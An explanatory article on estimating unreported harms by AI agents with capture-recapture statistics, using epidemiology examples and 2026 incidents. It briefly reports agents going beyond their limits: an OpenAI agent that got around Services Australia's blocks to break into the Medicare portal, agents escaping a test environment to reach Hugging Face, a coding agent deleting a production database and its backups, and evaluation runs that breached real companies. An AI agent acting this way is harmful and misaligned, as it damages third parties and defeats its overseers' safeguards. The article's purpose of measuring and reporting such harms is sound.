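# Estimating the undiscovered harms of AI agents by capture-recapture

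## How two incomplete sources give an estimate of the total

Capture-recapture is a statistical method for estimating how many things exist when every available count has missed some of them. It needs at least two incomplete records of the same kind of event and a way to tell which events appear in both. An analyst uses the size of the overlap to estimate how many events are in neither record. Biologists developed the method to count fish and birds. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease doctors never reported, and software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after reviewers have inspected a program. The method could in principle also apply to the harms that AI agents do. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. A harm is one event in which an agent's action damaged a real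 party, such as a company, a public body or a private person.

### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal model at OpenAI was researching public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament, describes how the agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Blocks set up by Services Australia, the government agency that runs the site, repeatedly stopped the agent. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent tried other routes, reached both public and non-public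 files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI later told the agency that the model could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had called the impact "relatively minor". The government still had to close the portal and move its data to more secure systems, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

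For almost two months, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government seems to have known about the Medicare break-in. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began searching its past runs for similar behaviour. Its security team reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs and had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The public learned of the break-in on 24 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

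On 23 September, public records showed no known break-ins by AI agents to Australian government systems, and a day later they showed one. The count rose to two in early October, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also hacked into a New South Wales government website and reached historical non-public data, as The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reported. Both break-ins dated from June, so the count had risen because people had looked for them. OpenAI was still looking, and had notified more than 100 organisations and expected to notify others. Not every notification stands for a harm, since OpenAI said it preferred to notify even in unclear cases. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the review reached back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on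 breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

A harm is counted only if somebody notices it, recognises that an agent caused it, and reports it. In the Medicare case, the developer could choose whether to report, and Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes the government's plan to make such reporting compulsory. A recorded count is therefore a minimum, provided that the records are genuine and no harm is counted twice. It doesn't show how many harms are missing. If two break-ins are recorded, the true number could be two or two hundred.

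Any channel that records harms can serve as a source, which statisticians usually call a "list". Examples include a developer's own monitoring, user complaints, victims' security logs, and the press. Another is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, which lists the Medicare break-in as Incident 1707. Pooling several sources raises the minimum, but it still leaves out the unseen count, the number of harms that no source recorded. Capture-recapture tries to estimate that number from the overlap, the harms that two or more sources recorded.

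### From marked fish to matched records

A biologist can estimate how many fish a lake holds without catching them all. She nets some, marks them and puts them back. Once they have mixed with the rest, she nets a second batch and looks for marks. If a quarter of the second batch are marked, then the first batch was probably about a quarter of the lake's fish, so the lake holds roughly four times the number she marked.

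The Danish fisheries biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen worked with marked plaice in the 1890s, and in 1930 the American ornithologist Frederick Lincoln estimated the number of wild ducks from the leg bands that hunters sent back. The basic formula is named after both men. In 1949 Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming applied the same idea to people by comparing two separate records of births and deaths in India. A name in the first record counted as marked, and if it also appeared in the second, it counted as recaptured. Epidemiologists adopted this form of the method, using doctors' notifications and laboratory reports as the two records. In software engineering, two reviewers read the same program separately, and the faults that both of them find count as recaptures.

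Harms done by agents would resemble the disease case. The same event may appear in both a developer's monitoring records and user complaints, although no one can mark a harm, release it and catch it again.

### The two-by-two table and its empty cell

In an invented example, a developer's monitor (source A) records 60 harms by its agents over a fixed period, and user reports (source B) record 40. An analyst compares the two sets of records and finds 12 harms in both. Every harm falls into one of four cells, depending on whether each source recorded it.

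| | In source B | Not in source B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In source A | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Not in source A | 28 | ? | ? |
| Total | 40 | ? | ? |

The analyst can fill three of the cells by counting the 12 + 48 + 28 = 88 harms that at least one source recorded. The fourth cell is for harms in neither source. The analyst cannot fill it from the existing records, so the total remains unknown.

To fill the cell, the analyst uses source B to estimate what share of all harms source A recorded. Source A recorded 12 of the 40 harms in source B, or 30 per cent. If the harms in source B are as likely as other harms to appear in source A, then source A recorded about 30 per cent of all harms. It recorded 60 harms, which is 30 per cent of 200, so the estimated total is 200 and the estimated unseen count is 200 − 88 = 112.

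Swapping the sources gives the same estimate. Source B recorded 12 of source A's 60 harms, or 20 per cent. If source B also recorded 20 per cent of all harms, then its 40 harms are 20 per cent of the total, and the total is 200.

In symbols, let n1 be the number of harms in source A, n2 the number in source B, m the overlap and N the unknown total. The assumption is that source A recorded the same share of source B's harms as it did of all harms:

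m / n2 = n1 / N

Rearranging gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N = n1 × n2 / m

With the invented numbers, N = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

A second derivation makes clearer why the method needs so little information. Let p1 be the chance that source A records any given harm, and p2 the same chance for source B. Statisticians call these the capture probabilities. On average source A will hold N × p1 harms and source B will hold N × p2. If the two sources are independent, so that a harm's being in one does not change its chance of being in the other, the chance that both record it is p1 × p2, and on average the overlap will be N × p1 × p2. Now divide the product of the first two quantities by the third:

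(N × p1) × (N × p2) / (N × p1 × p2) = N

Both probabilities cancel, so the analyst does not need to know how good either source is. Even two poor sources can support an estimate, but a single source cannot, however good it is, because there is nothing to test it against. The method takes the probability that both sources record a harm to be p1 × p2, which holds only if the sources are independent. The analyst cannot confirm independence from the three filled cells, because it also depends on the fourth, the number of harms both sources missed.

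We can also compute the empty cell directly. If the two sources are independent, the ratio between the two cells in the top row should match the ratio in the bottom row, so the missing number is 48 × 28 / 12 = 112, as before.

### Why a small overlap gives an unstable total

Because the overlap is in the denominator, an overlap that is too small by chance raises the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. Suppose an overlap of 12 would give the correct total in the example, 200. An overlap of 15 gives 160, which is 40 too low, while an overlap of 9 gives about 267, which is 67 too high. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is therefore somewhat too high on average. If the overlap is zero, the formula gives no estimate.

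In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman, writing about counts of animals, proposed a correction that removes most of this bias. It adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one at the end:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the invented example this is 61 × 41 / 13 − 1, or about 191. The usual 95 per cent interval around it is

N ± 1.96 × √[ (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2)) ]

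The square root here is about 37.7, and 1.96 times that is about 74, so the interval runs from about 117 to about 265. If the method's assumptions held and only chance decided which harms each source recorded, roughly 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true total. The interval accounts only for this chance variation, so when the assumptions fail, the true total can lie far outside it.

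Even in this fairly favorable case, the upper limit of the interval is more than twice the lower limit. The next table keeps the two sources at 60 and 40 harms and changes only the overlap.

| Overlap | Harms seen | Lincoln-Petersen | Chapman | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 120 | 118 | 90 to 146 |
| 12 | 88 | 200 | 191 | 117 to 265 |
| 3 | 97 | 800 | 624 | 121 to 1,128 |
| 2 | 98 | 1,200 | 833 | 66 to 1,600 |

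The number of harms seen hardly changes from the first row to the last, but the estimated total grows tenfold by the Lincoln-Petersen formula and sevenfold by Chapman's. With an overlap of 3, if the analyst concludes that one match was a mistake, the Lincoln-Petersen total rises from 800 to 1,200. With an overlap of 12, removing one match raises it only from 200 to 218.

The interval in the last row also starts too low, at 66, when the two sources have already recorded 98 separate harms. The formula places the same distance on both sides of the estimate, but when the overlap is tiny the real uncertainty is lopsided, because the total could be far above the estimate but not below the number already recorded. With only two or three matches, an analyst can conclude little more than that the total is probably well above the recorded count.

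### Hepatitis A in Catalonia

Hepatitis A, a viral liver infection, often causes no jaundice in small children, and doctors do not report every case they see. *Hepatitis A surveillance* (Carmona, Vilaró and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to real records to estimate how many cases the authorities in Catalonia, a Spanish region of 7.5 million people, missed between 2011 and 2015.

The researchers' first source was the statutory disease reports, in which doctors must notify the health authority of any suspected case. The second was the microbiological reporting system, to which laboratories sent positive blood tests. Laboratories took part voluntarily in those years, and the system covered 82 per cent of the region's acute hospital beds. The researchers kept only cases that a laboratory had confirmed or that had a known link to a confirmed case. They matched the two databases by personal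 identification code, which 91 per cent of the cases had, and for the rest they compared details such as age, sex, date of report and hospital.

The doctors had reported 547 cases and the laboratories 216, with 105 in both. That makes 658 different patients in all.

| | In laboratory reports | Not in laboratory reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In doctors' reports | 105 | 442 | 547 |
| Not in doctors' reports | 111 | 463 (estimated) | 574 |
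| Total | 216 | 905 | 1,121 |

Chapman's formula gives 548 × 217 / 106 − 1, or 1,121 cases, with an interval from 985 to 1,258. By this estimate, the doctors' reports contained 48.8 per cent of all cases and the laboratory reports 19.3 per cent. Together they contained 58.7 per cent, so about four cases in ten were in neither. The interval is narrow, about 12 per cent either way, because the overlap of 105 cases is large enough.

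The estimate of 1,121 assumes that the two sources were independent. As evidence that they were, Carmona and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.99. This is the product of the "both" and "neither" cells divided by the product of the other two, and it equals one under independence. But the formula assumed independence to produce the 463 in the "neither" cell, so 105 × 463 / (442 × 111) would come out close to one even if the sources were linked. There is some reason to suspect that they were, because a doctor who suspects hepatitis A will often order the blood test that puts the patient into the laboratory's records. A positive link of that kind makes the estimate too low.

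Splitting the cases by age raises a different doubt about the estimate. Doctors' reports contained an estimated 77 per cent of cases in children under 15 but only 26 per cent of cases in older patients. When the researchers applied the formula to each group separately, they got 393 cases among the children and 959 among the older patients. The total, 1,352, is above the upper end of the interval for the single estimate. This kind of gap arises when one group is easier to find than another in both sources, as the children were here. Carmona and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for age, country of birth and several other characteristics, which gave 1,120, with a wider interval of 876 to 1,525. They took its agreement with the single estimate of 1,121 as a sign that the result is robust, but the total from the two age groups makes that less convincing.

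The exercise is still useful, although the third digit of the estimate, 1,121, is unreliable. If the estimate is even roughly right, the doctors and laboratories together missed many cases. The health authority also learned that it was missing cases most often among adults.

### The conditions behind the formula

Carmona and colleagues list four conditions for the method, and a fifth, that the records be true, is implicit in the arithmetic. Put in terms of harms, they are these:

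- The population is closed, which means that both sources draw on one fixed set of harms that neither grows nor shrinks during the comparison.
- Matching is correct, so that the analyst links two records exactly when they describe the same harm.
- There are no false reports, and every record in either source refers to a harm that really happened.
- The sources are independent, meaning that a harm's being in one source does not change its chance of being in the other.
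- All harms are equally catchable, in the sense that every harm has the same capture probability in a given source.

The first condition requires a decision about which events belong to the set. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* (Boender, Op de Coul and colleagues, 2020) compared a register of HIV patients in care with the national register of notifiable diseases for 2013 to 2016. The HIV register had 213 new hepatitis C infections and the national one had 142 in people with known HIV, with 107 in both. The estimated total was 282, with an interval from 264 to 301. The national register also had 58 infections in people with no recorded HIV status. When the researchers added those, the overlap rose to 129 and the estimated total to 330, with an interval from 309 to 351. The second interval lies entirely above the first, so the choice of whom to include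 changed the estimate by more than the chance error in either one.

Reporting delays cause a similar difficulty for agent harms. The Medicare break-in happened in June, entered OpenAI's records by August and reached the press in late September. An analyst who compared OpenAI's records with newspaper reports in August would have counted the break-in as a harm that only one source had recorded. The remedy is to define the study period by when the harms happened, then wait until both sources have had time to record them. How long to wait is unclear while a developer is still reviewing old runs.

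False reports make the estimated total too high. If 10 of the monitor's 60 harms in the invented example were false alarms, no user would have reported them, so the overlap would still be 12. The formula gives 200 with all 60 reports, but 50 × 40 / 12, or about 167, with only the 50 genuine harms. Missed matches also make the estimate too high, because each pair of records that the analyst fails to link reduces the overlap. Wrongly linked pairs make the estimate too low.

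Of the method's conditions, independence between sources is the one the Medicare case breaks most clearly. By October the break-in appeared in OpenAI's files, Services Australia's records, the press and a public incident database, but all of these entries came from one discovery. Services Australia knew of the break-in only because OpenAI had emailed it, and the newspapers knew only because the prime minister had told them. An analyst who counted the break-in as a match between OpenAI's records and the government's would be treating the government as having found it independently, and the estimated total would be too low.

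## What counts as one harm, and when two reports describe the same one

An analyst who counts harms has to decide what one harm is, a question that a biologist counting fish never faces. The capture-recapture formula gives a total even if she hasn't decided. That total estimates how many events could have appeared in both sources, so it has no clear meaning if the sources record different kinds of event.

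In the invented example, the monitor recorded 60 harms, users reported 40, and 12 appeared in both. Suppose 10 of the monitor's records describe attempts that a safeguard stopped before they did any damage. Users had nothing to notice, so these 10 records act as false cases and raise the estimated total from 167 to 200. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, cites Brenner's general rule that false cases in one of two sources inflate the estimate by a factor of one divided by the share of that source's records that are genuine. Here that share is 50/60, and 167 × 60/50 = 200.

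False records that appear in both sources have the opposite effect, because they add to the overlap. Suppose users and the monitor both attribute to an agent four faults that a person caused. Without these four, the counts are 56, 36 and 8, and the estimated total is 252. The safest remedy is to read every record. Two of the studies in the French review did this, with just over 200 medical files each.

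### Hard cases

Defining a harm as one event that damaged a real party still leaves room for dispute. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's customers also lost reservations and records, so the developer's log would show one deletion while dozens of customers might complain. A workable rule is to count one harm for each party whose systems, accounts or property the agent acted on, and to treat the resulting losses to others as part of the same harm, which makes the PocketOS deletion one harm.

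The same rule should apply to a campaign against many targets, but sources may not follow it. The AI Incident Database has a single record for an espionage campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Claude Code, a coding agent, against roughly 30 targets. Any victims who reported it would do so separately. Suppose the monitor's 60 harms include 10 victims of one campaign, four of whom also appear in the user reports. If the developer files the campaign as one entry, its 60 harms become 51 and the overlap falls from 12 to 9, because one entry can pair with only one report. The estimated total rises from 200 to 51 × 40 / 9, or 227, although the harms are the same.

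An error that an agent repeats in a thousand runs is a thousand harms by this definition, though an engineer might see a single fault. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, discussed the same problem for facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints in the Palestinian territories. If people reported every misidentification, editors of the AI Incident Database could not index each one by hand. They proposed grouping such repeats as "variants" of the first incident, meaning events with the same system and causes and similar harms. An analyst can use either unit, provided that both sources use it. Counting faults, as software inspectors do, shows how many kinds of failure nobody has found, and counting events shows how often agents did damage. An estimate based on events is less reliable than you would expect from their number, because whoever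 spots the fault can search the logs and find hundreds of its harms at once.

An analyst estimating harms has to remove near misses from every source before comparing the sources, because a near miss harmed nobody. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts a near miss as an incident if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power qualifies, while a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also calls both harm events and near misses "incidents", but distinguishes between them.

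A researcher's demonstration usually falls outside the count for the same reason. The guide normally excludes proof-of-concept attacks that harmed nobody, and *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, omits tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. But damage to a real party during a test still counts as a harm, whatever the developer intended. For example, the database has a separate record for a cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly compromised a real company's production systems.

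The hardest case is a harm that builds up with no single event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the algorithm's harm began or ended, and editors could file one incident or one for each family. No agent was involved, but an agent that processed claims for a year and underpaid many people slightly would raise the same questions. If both sources identify the people affected, the analyst can count people. Capture-recapture does not apply to harms with no identifiable victims, as when a recommendation system pushes a whole society towards false beliefs, because there is nothing to match.

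### A window of actions and a reading date

Agents act every day, so the analyst has to close the population by choosing a window for the actions and a date for reading the sources. She might include agent actions from 1 January to 30 June, copy both sources on 31 December, and ignore anything they add later. A harm belongs to the set if the action fell inside the window and the damage had happened by the reading date. If an agent planted a backdoor in a system in June and someone first used it the following January, that harm is not in the set.

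Public records don't always give the date an analyst needs. Editors of the AI Incident Database prefer the date of the event, then the date when harm first occurred, and otherwise use the date of a lawsuit, first report or publication. The record of the espionage campaign is dated 13 November 2025, which is probably the date of disclosure, because Anthropic published its report that month, after it had blocked the intrusions. Record numbers don't reliably show when an incident happened either. Between February and April 2026, the editors added four records of manipulated videos in Croatia that dated from 2023 and 2024. An incident in which an AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data is dated 18 March 2026, but the editors added it only between May and July. An analyst who read the database at the end of April would have missed it.

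A tuberculosis study shows how much the time window for matching records can affect an estimate. *Inventory study on completeness of tuberculosis case notifications in Poland in 2018* compared the national register of patients with laboratory records. At first, 534 patients in the 2018 laboratory data had no entry in the 2018 register, but the researchers found 456 of them in the 2017 and 2019 registers, leaving 78. They also found 255 patients from the 2018 register in the laboratory data for the neighbouring years. The simple two-source formula, applied to the study's counts, gives about 4,690 patients when both sources cover only 2018 and about 4,160 after these corrections, so splitting the records by calendar year added more than 500 patients to the estimate.

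Even with a good window, the unseen count includes harms that will surface after the reading date, as the Medicare break-in did when OpenAI searched its old runs. It also includes harms that will never surface, perhaps because a company deleted the logs. In the invented example, the unseen count is 112, and we can't tell from the overlap how many of those harms belong to each group.

Counting the harms from the same window again later would help a little. Suppose that after six months the monitor has found 75 of the harms, users have reported 50, and 19 are in both sets. The estimated total is about 197, close to the first estimate, and the two sources now cover 106 harms instead of 88. So 18 of the 112 unseen harms were discovered late. The remaining 91 or so could appear next year or never. If the estimate of unseen harms stopped falling after several recounts, the analyst might suspect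 that the rest would stay hidden, but one new search of old logs could prove her wrong.

### Missed links and false links

Carmona and colleagues could match most hepatitis patients by a personal identification code, but agent harms have no such code. A developer's log may identify an account, a run and the second at which a command was sent, while a victim's complaint gives a company's name and a rough date. Press stories may give neither. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a paper on the website of the research centre GovAI, argues that reporting based on public data leaves out the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its browser history. Those details would tie a news story to a particular run.

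Record linkage is the process of deciding which records describe the same thing. Typically, a program scores how well pairs of records agree on details such as date, victim, system and type of damage. Pairs that score above a threshold count as matches, and a person may read the doubtful ones. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. Zult, de Wolf and colleagues note in *A General Framework for Multiple-Recapture Estimation that Incorporates Linkage Error Correction* (2021) that matching by indirect details, even name and address, is often imperfect, and that the errors generally bias the estimated total.

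In the invented example, an analyst who misses a quarter of the 12 true matches finds only nine, and the estimated total rises from 200 to 267. If she finds all 12 but adds three false ones, the overlap is 15 and the estimate falls to 160. Only the net error affects the estimate, so if she makes both mistakes, the overlap is 12 again and the estimate is 200, although a quarter of her pairs are wrong.

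Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, proposed a correction that uses this fact. The analyst takes a random sample of records from one source and has someone recheck each of them with great care against the other source. Each missed link scores +1, each false link scores −1, and every other record scores zero. She adds up the scores and multiplies the sum by the number of records in the source divided by the number in the sample. The result, d, is an estimate of missed links minus false links, and the corrected total is

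N = n1 × n2 / (m + d)

Suppose she found nine matches and rechecks 20 of the monitor's 60 records. If she finds one missed link, d is 60/20 × 1 = 3, the overlap becomes 12 and the total returns to 200. If the sample contains no missed links, the total stays at 267, and if it contains two, the total drops to 160. With sources this small, she should recheck all 60 records.

Račinskij tested the formula on simulated populations of 1,000, with sources that covered 70 to 90 per cent of the population. Ignoring the linkage errors made the total wrong by up to 4.5 per cent on average, and the correction reduced this to less than 0.2 per cent. But the corrected totals varied at least about twice as much from run to run as totals from perfect matching. His simulated recheck caught every error, but a real one would miss some.

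Those small errors are a poor guide to agent harms, because the same false-link rate distorts the estimate much more when the overlap is small. Suppose an analyst wrongly links 5 per cent of the records that have no true partner. If two sources cover 90 and 80 per cent of a population of 1,000, about 720 records in the first source have partners and 180 do not. Those 180 produce nine false links, which make the overlap about 1 per cent too large. In the invented example, the 48 unmatched records produce 2.4 false links on top of only 12 true ones. The overlap is then 20 per cent too large, and the estimated total falls from 200 to 167.

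Statisticians have also tried to correct the total for matching errors without a manual recheck. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) compared several such methods by simulation. Ignoring the errors left the totals between 4.3 and 5.5 per cent too low. One correction, the univariate neighbor model, came within 0.4 per cent of the true total in every scenario. A 2019 estimator by Račinskij and colleagues was almost exact in one scenario but 7.8 per cent too low in another, worse than making no correction. For a few dozen harms, reading the reports carefully is probably safer than using any of these models.

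### How the two public databases group reports

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor seem natural sources of records of agent harms, but they group reports in different ways. In the AI Incident Database, volunteers and staff submit sources, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which event each one describes. A later article, lawsuit or regulator's finding about the same event goes into the existing record. The one exception the database's guide permits is that a whole campaign and a single attack within it may have separate records, if each is useful on its own. A single harm can therefore appear twice, so the analyst has to count either campaigns or individual attacks throughout.

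The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a largely automatic process. A news service supplies clusters of articles that cover the same event. Large language models (the kind of AI that writes text) sort the clusters into incidents that led to harm, hazards that could plausibly have done so, and unrelated events. The monitor then uses another model to compare each new summary with the ten most similar ones already there and determine whether to group them. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The parliamentary hearing on the Medicare break-in was on 6 October, 12 days after the first reports on 24 September, so one break-in could easily have two entries.

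Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and stories about general patterns, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches for 2025, of which three were reports of safety tests and three were composite stories. These cases involved chatbots, not agents, but stories about agents would pass through the same editors and software.

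The effect of duplicates depends on how the analyst links them. Suppose each of the 40 harms in the user reports appears twice, making 80 entries. If she lets each of the monitor's harms match only one entry, the overlap stays at 12 and the estimated total doubles to 400. If she links both copies, the overlap becomes 24 and the estimate returns to 200, but the usual interval will be too narrow because she has counted the same evidence twice. The table shows the results of comparing the two databases without first cleaning them.

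| Kind of report | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Likely effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Incident | Hazard | Too high if she compares only incidents |
| Article weeks after the event | Joins the existing record | Probably a new entry | Too high |
| Campaign with many targets | One record, sometimes with extra records for single attacks | One entry or several, depending on the news coverage | Wrong in either direction |
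| Story about a general pattern | Normally outside the incident count | Sometimes an incident | Too high |

Enkrypt AI expects duplicate submissions to its *Agent Incident Registry*. A database should merge duplicates but record who sent each report, because capture-recapture relies on the overlap between sources. According to Wei and Heim, reports from air traffic staff make up 7 per cent of the US government's reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, and add information to another 7 per cent that duplicate other sources. If the government kept only one anonymous entry for each collision, nobody could use the duplicates to estimate how many collisions went unreported.

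### Counting events is not measuring damage

The estimate counts a deleted file and the loss of a company's whole database as one event each. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to judge how many harms the 12 matching records for 2025 represented, and got a range of 10,014 to 110,025. Nearly all of these harms came from two composite stories. Counting the records as 12 equal harms would therefore give almost no information about how many people the chatbots had affected.

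She also cannot assume that the unseen harms resemble the recorded ones. Mengesha and colleagues argue that sudden, dramatic harms to well-resourced English-speaking victims are the most likely to enter a database, while slow, diffuse harms to marginalised people rarely do. Suppose the 88 recorded harms cost 10,000 dollars each on average, or 880,000 dollars in all. Multiplying 10,000 by the estimated total of 200 harms gives 2 million dollars, but this is correct only if the 112 unseen harms cost the same on average. If most of them were too trivial for anyone to report, the true figure could be little more than 880,000. One data theft that the victim never noticed could push it far above 2 million.

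## When the sources are not independent

The formula assumes that the two sources are independent. If they are not, the estimated total can be far from the truth, even when careful matching and a clear definition of harm have made the counts in the two-by-two table accurate. An analyst who knows how strongly the sources depend on each other can work out the direction and size of the error.

### How dependence changes the total

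Let p1 and p2 be the capture probabilities of sources A and B, and let p12 be the probability that both record a given harm. The sources are independent if p12 = p1 × p2, which means that B records the same share of the harms A found as of the harms A missed.

If they are not, the overlap is N × p12 on average, and the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives

(N × p1) × (N × p2) / (N × p12) = N × (p1 × p2 / p12)

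The estimate is therefore about p1 × p2 / p12 times the true total. If a harm in one source is more likely than other harms to be in the other source, the dependence is positive, p12 is larger than p1 × p2, and the estimate is too low. If it is less likely, the dependence is negative and the estimate is too high.

In the invented example, suppose that the true total is 200, the monitor records 30 per cent of harms and users report 20 per cent. If the sources were independent, 12 harms (6 per cent) would appear in both. An overlap of 18 harms (9 per cent) would give an estimate of 133, and an overlap of 8 (4 per cent) would give 300.

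Dependence between sources can distort the estimate most when they have missed most harms, which is also when an analyst most needs the estimate. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller source, so the estimate can't be lower than the number of harms in the larger one. If each source finds 90 per cent of all harms, the overlap must be between 80 and 90 per cent of the total, so the estimate can be at most 10 per cent too low or about 1 per cent too high. If each finds 20 per cent, the estimate could be as low as a fifth of the true total, and it has no upper limit because the overlap could be close to zero.

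### A referral between two sources

Suppose that agents cause 1,000 harms in a year. A developer's monitor finds 200 of them, and a public register independently finds 200. The overlap is 40 and the estimate is 1,000. Now suppose that the developer checks the register and reports half of the 160 harms it is missing from the monitor's records. The register now holds 280 harms, 120 of them also in the monitor's records, and the estimate falls to 200 × 280 / 120, or 467.

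The two sources together hold 360 different harms both before and after the referrals. Another 640 harms are in neither source, but the formula now estimates that number at 107. The next table varies the share of missing harms that the developer passes on.

| Share passed on | Harms in the register | Overlap | Harms in either source | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 360 | 1,000 |
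| 10% | 216 | 56 | 360 | 771 |
| 25% | 240 | 80 | 360 | 600 |
| 50% | 280 | 120 | 360 | 467 |
| All | 360 | 200 | 360 | 360 |

Sixteen referrals in a year are enough to lower the estimated total by almost a quarter. The interval doesn't show the error either. When the developer passes on half of the missing harms, Chapman's formula gives 466 with an interval from 426 to 505, which looks precise but is less than half the true total.

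Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call cases that one source passes to another "precaptured". They compare the practice to netting some fish, keeping a few aside, and then counting those few in the second catch. If one source would find a share p of the cases by itself, and a second source passes on a share q of its own cases, the first source will hold p + q × (1 − p) of the second's cases. Here the register finds 20 per cent of harms by itself and the monitor passes on half of its cases, so the register holds 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 60 per cent, of the monitor's cases, but still only 20 per cent of the harms that the monitor missed.

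If the register notes who sent each record, the analyst can delete the 80 referred records and get 1,000 again. This works only because the developer referred those harms after the register had missed them. Suppose instead that the developer sends half of its 200 harms straight away, including 20 that the register would have found anyway. The counts are again 200, 280 and 120, but deleting all 100 referred records leaves 180 harms in the register and an overlap of 20, which raises the estimate to 1,800. To avoid this, the analyst should set the 100 harms aside from both sources, estimate the rest as 100 × 180 / 20 = 900, and add the 100 back to get 1,000.

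So she needs to know when each source recorded a harm and who referred it, and Jones and colleagues recommend collecting this information during matching. Their examples suggest that referrals are common in medicine. Paediatricians and eye specialists send children with cataracts to each other, and two English malaria reporting systems tended to notify each other of cases.

### How sources of agent harms become dependent

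Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in through a referral from OpenAI, and any rule requiring developers to notify victims or regulators will produce more such referrals. Such a rule helps victims, but it makes the regulator's records useless as a second source unless the regulator separates the incidents it was told about from those it found itself.

Two sources may also draw on the same logs. After finding that its models had broken into three organisations, Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. If METR's reviewers read them without knowing Anthropic's findings, the overlap could help to estimate how many harms in those transcripts both had missed, but not how many harms had left no trace there. Suppose 500 of 1,000 harms appear in the logs and two teams, working independently, each find 40 per cent of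 those 500. Each team has 200 harms, the overlap is 80, and the estimate is 500, which is correct for the logs but only half the true total.

Monitors built on similar models can be statistically dependent even if the companies running them share no information. If two companies use closely related language models to look for damage, both monitors will probably miss the same kinds of damage, such as a slow corruption of data by commands that look harmless. They will also tend to catch the same obvious cases, so their findings will overlap more than they would by chance. This is a form of unequal catchability, in which the same harms are easier for both monitors to find.

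Databases that draw on the same news are closer to copies than to independent sources. Records of people killed by American police have this problem. *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, Ball and Lum's post for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, discusses an official estimate based on two government databases. In 26 of the 50 states, officials compiling one of them relied entirely on the media to identify killings. A killing that attracted reporters was probably also more likely to enter the other database, which the FBI ran.

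For AI agents, Anthropic's three break-ins show the chain clearly. The company announced them on 30 July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported the announcement the next day. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its public monitor dated 1 September, describes the same break-ins and the company's response. An analyst who treated the newspapers and the monitor as two independent sources would be comparing an original with its copy. If the newspapers had reported 50 harms and the monitor had taken all 40 of its entries from them, the formula would give 50 × 40 / 40 = 50, and she would conclude that the press had missed nothing.

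### A disclosure that set off a search

Publicity can also change what other people look for. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review in response to OpenAI's 21 July disclosure that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic started reading transcripts on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found six that had led to break-ins, four of them at the same organisation.

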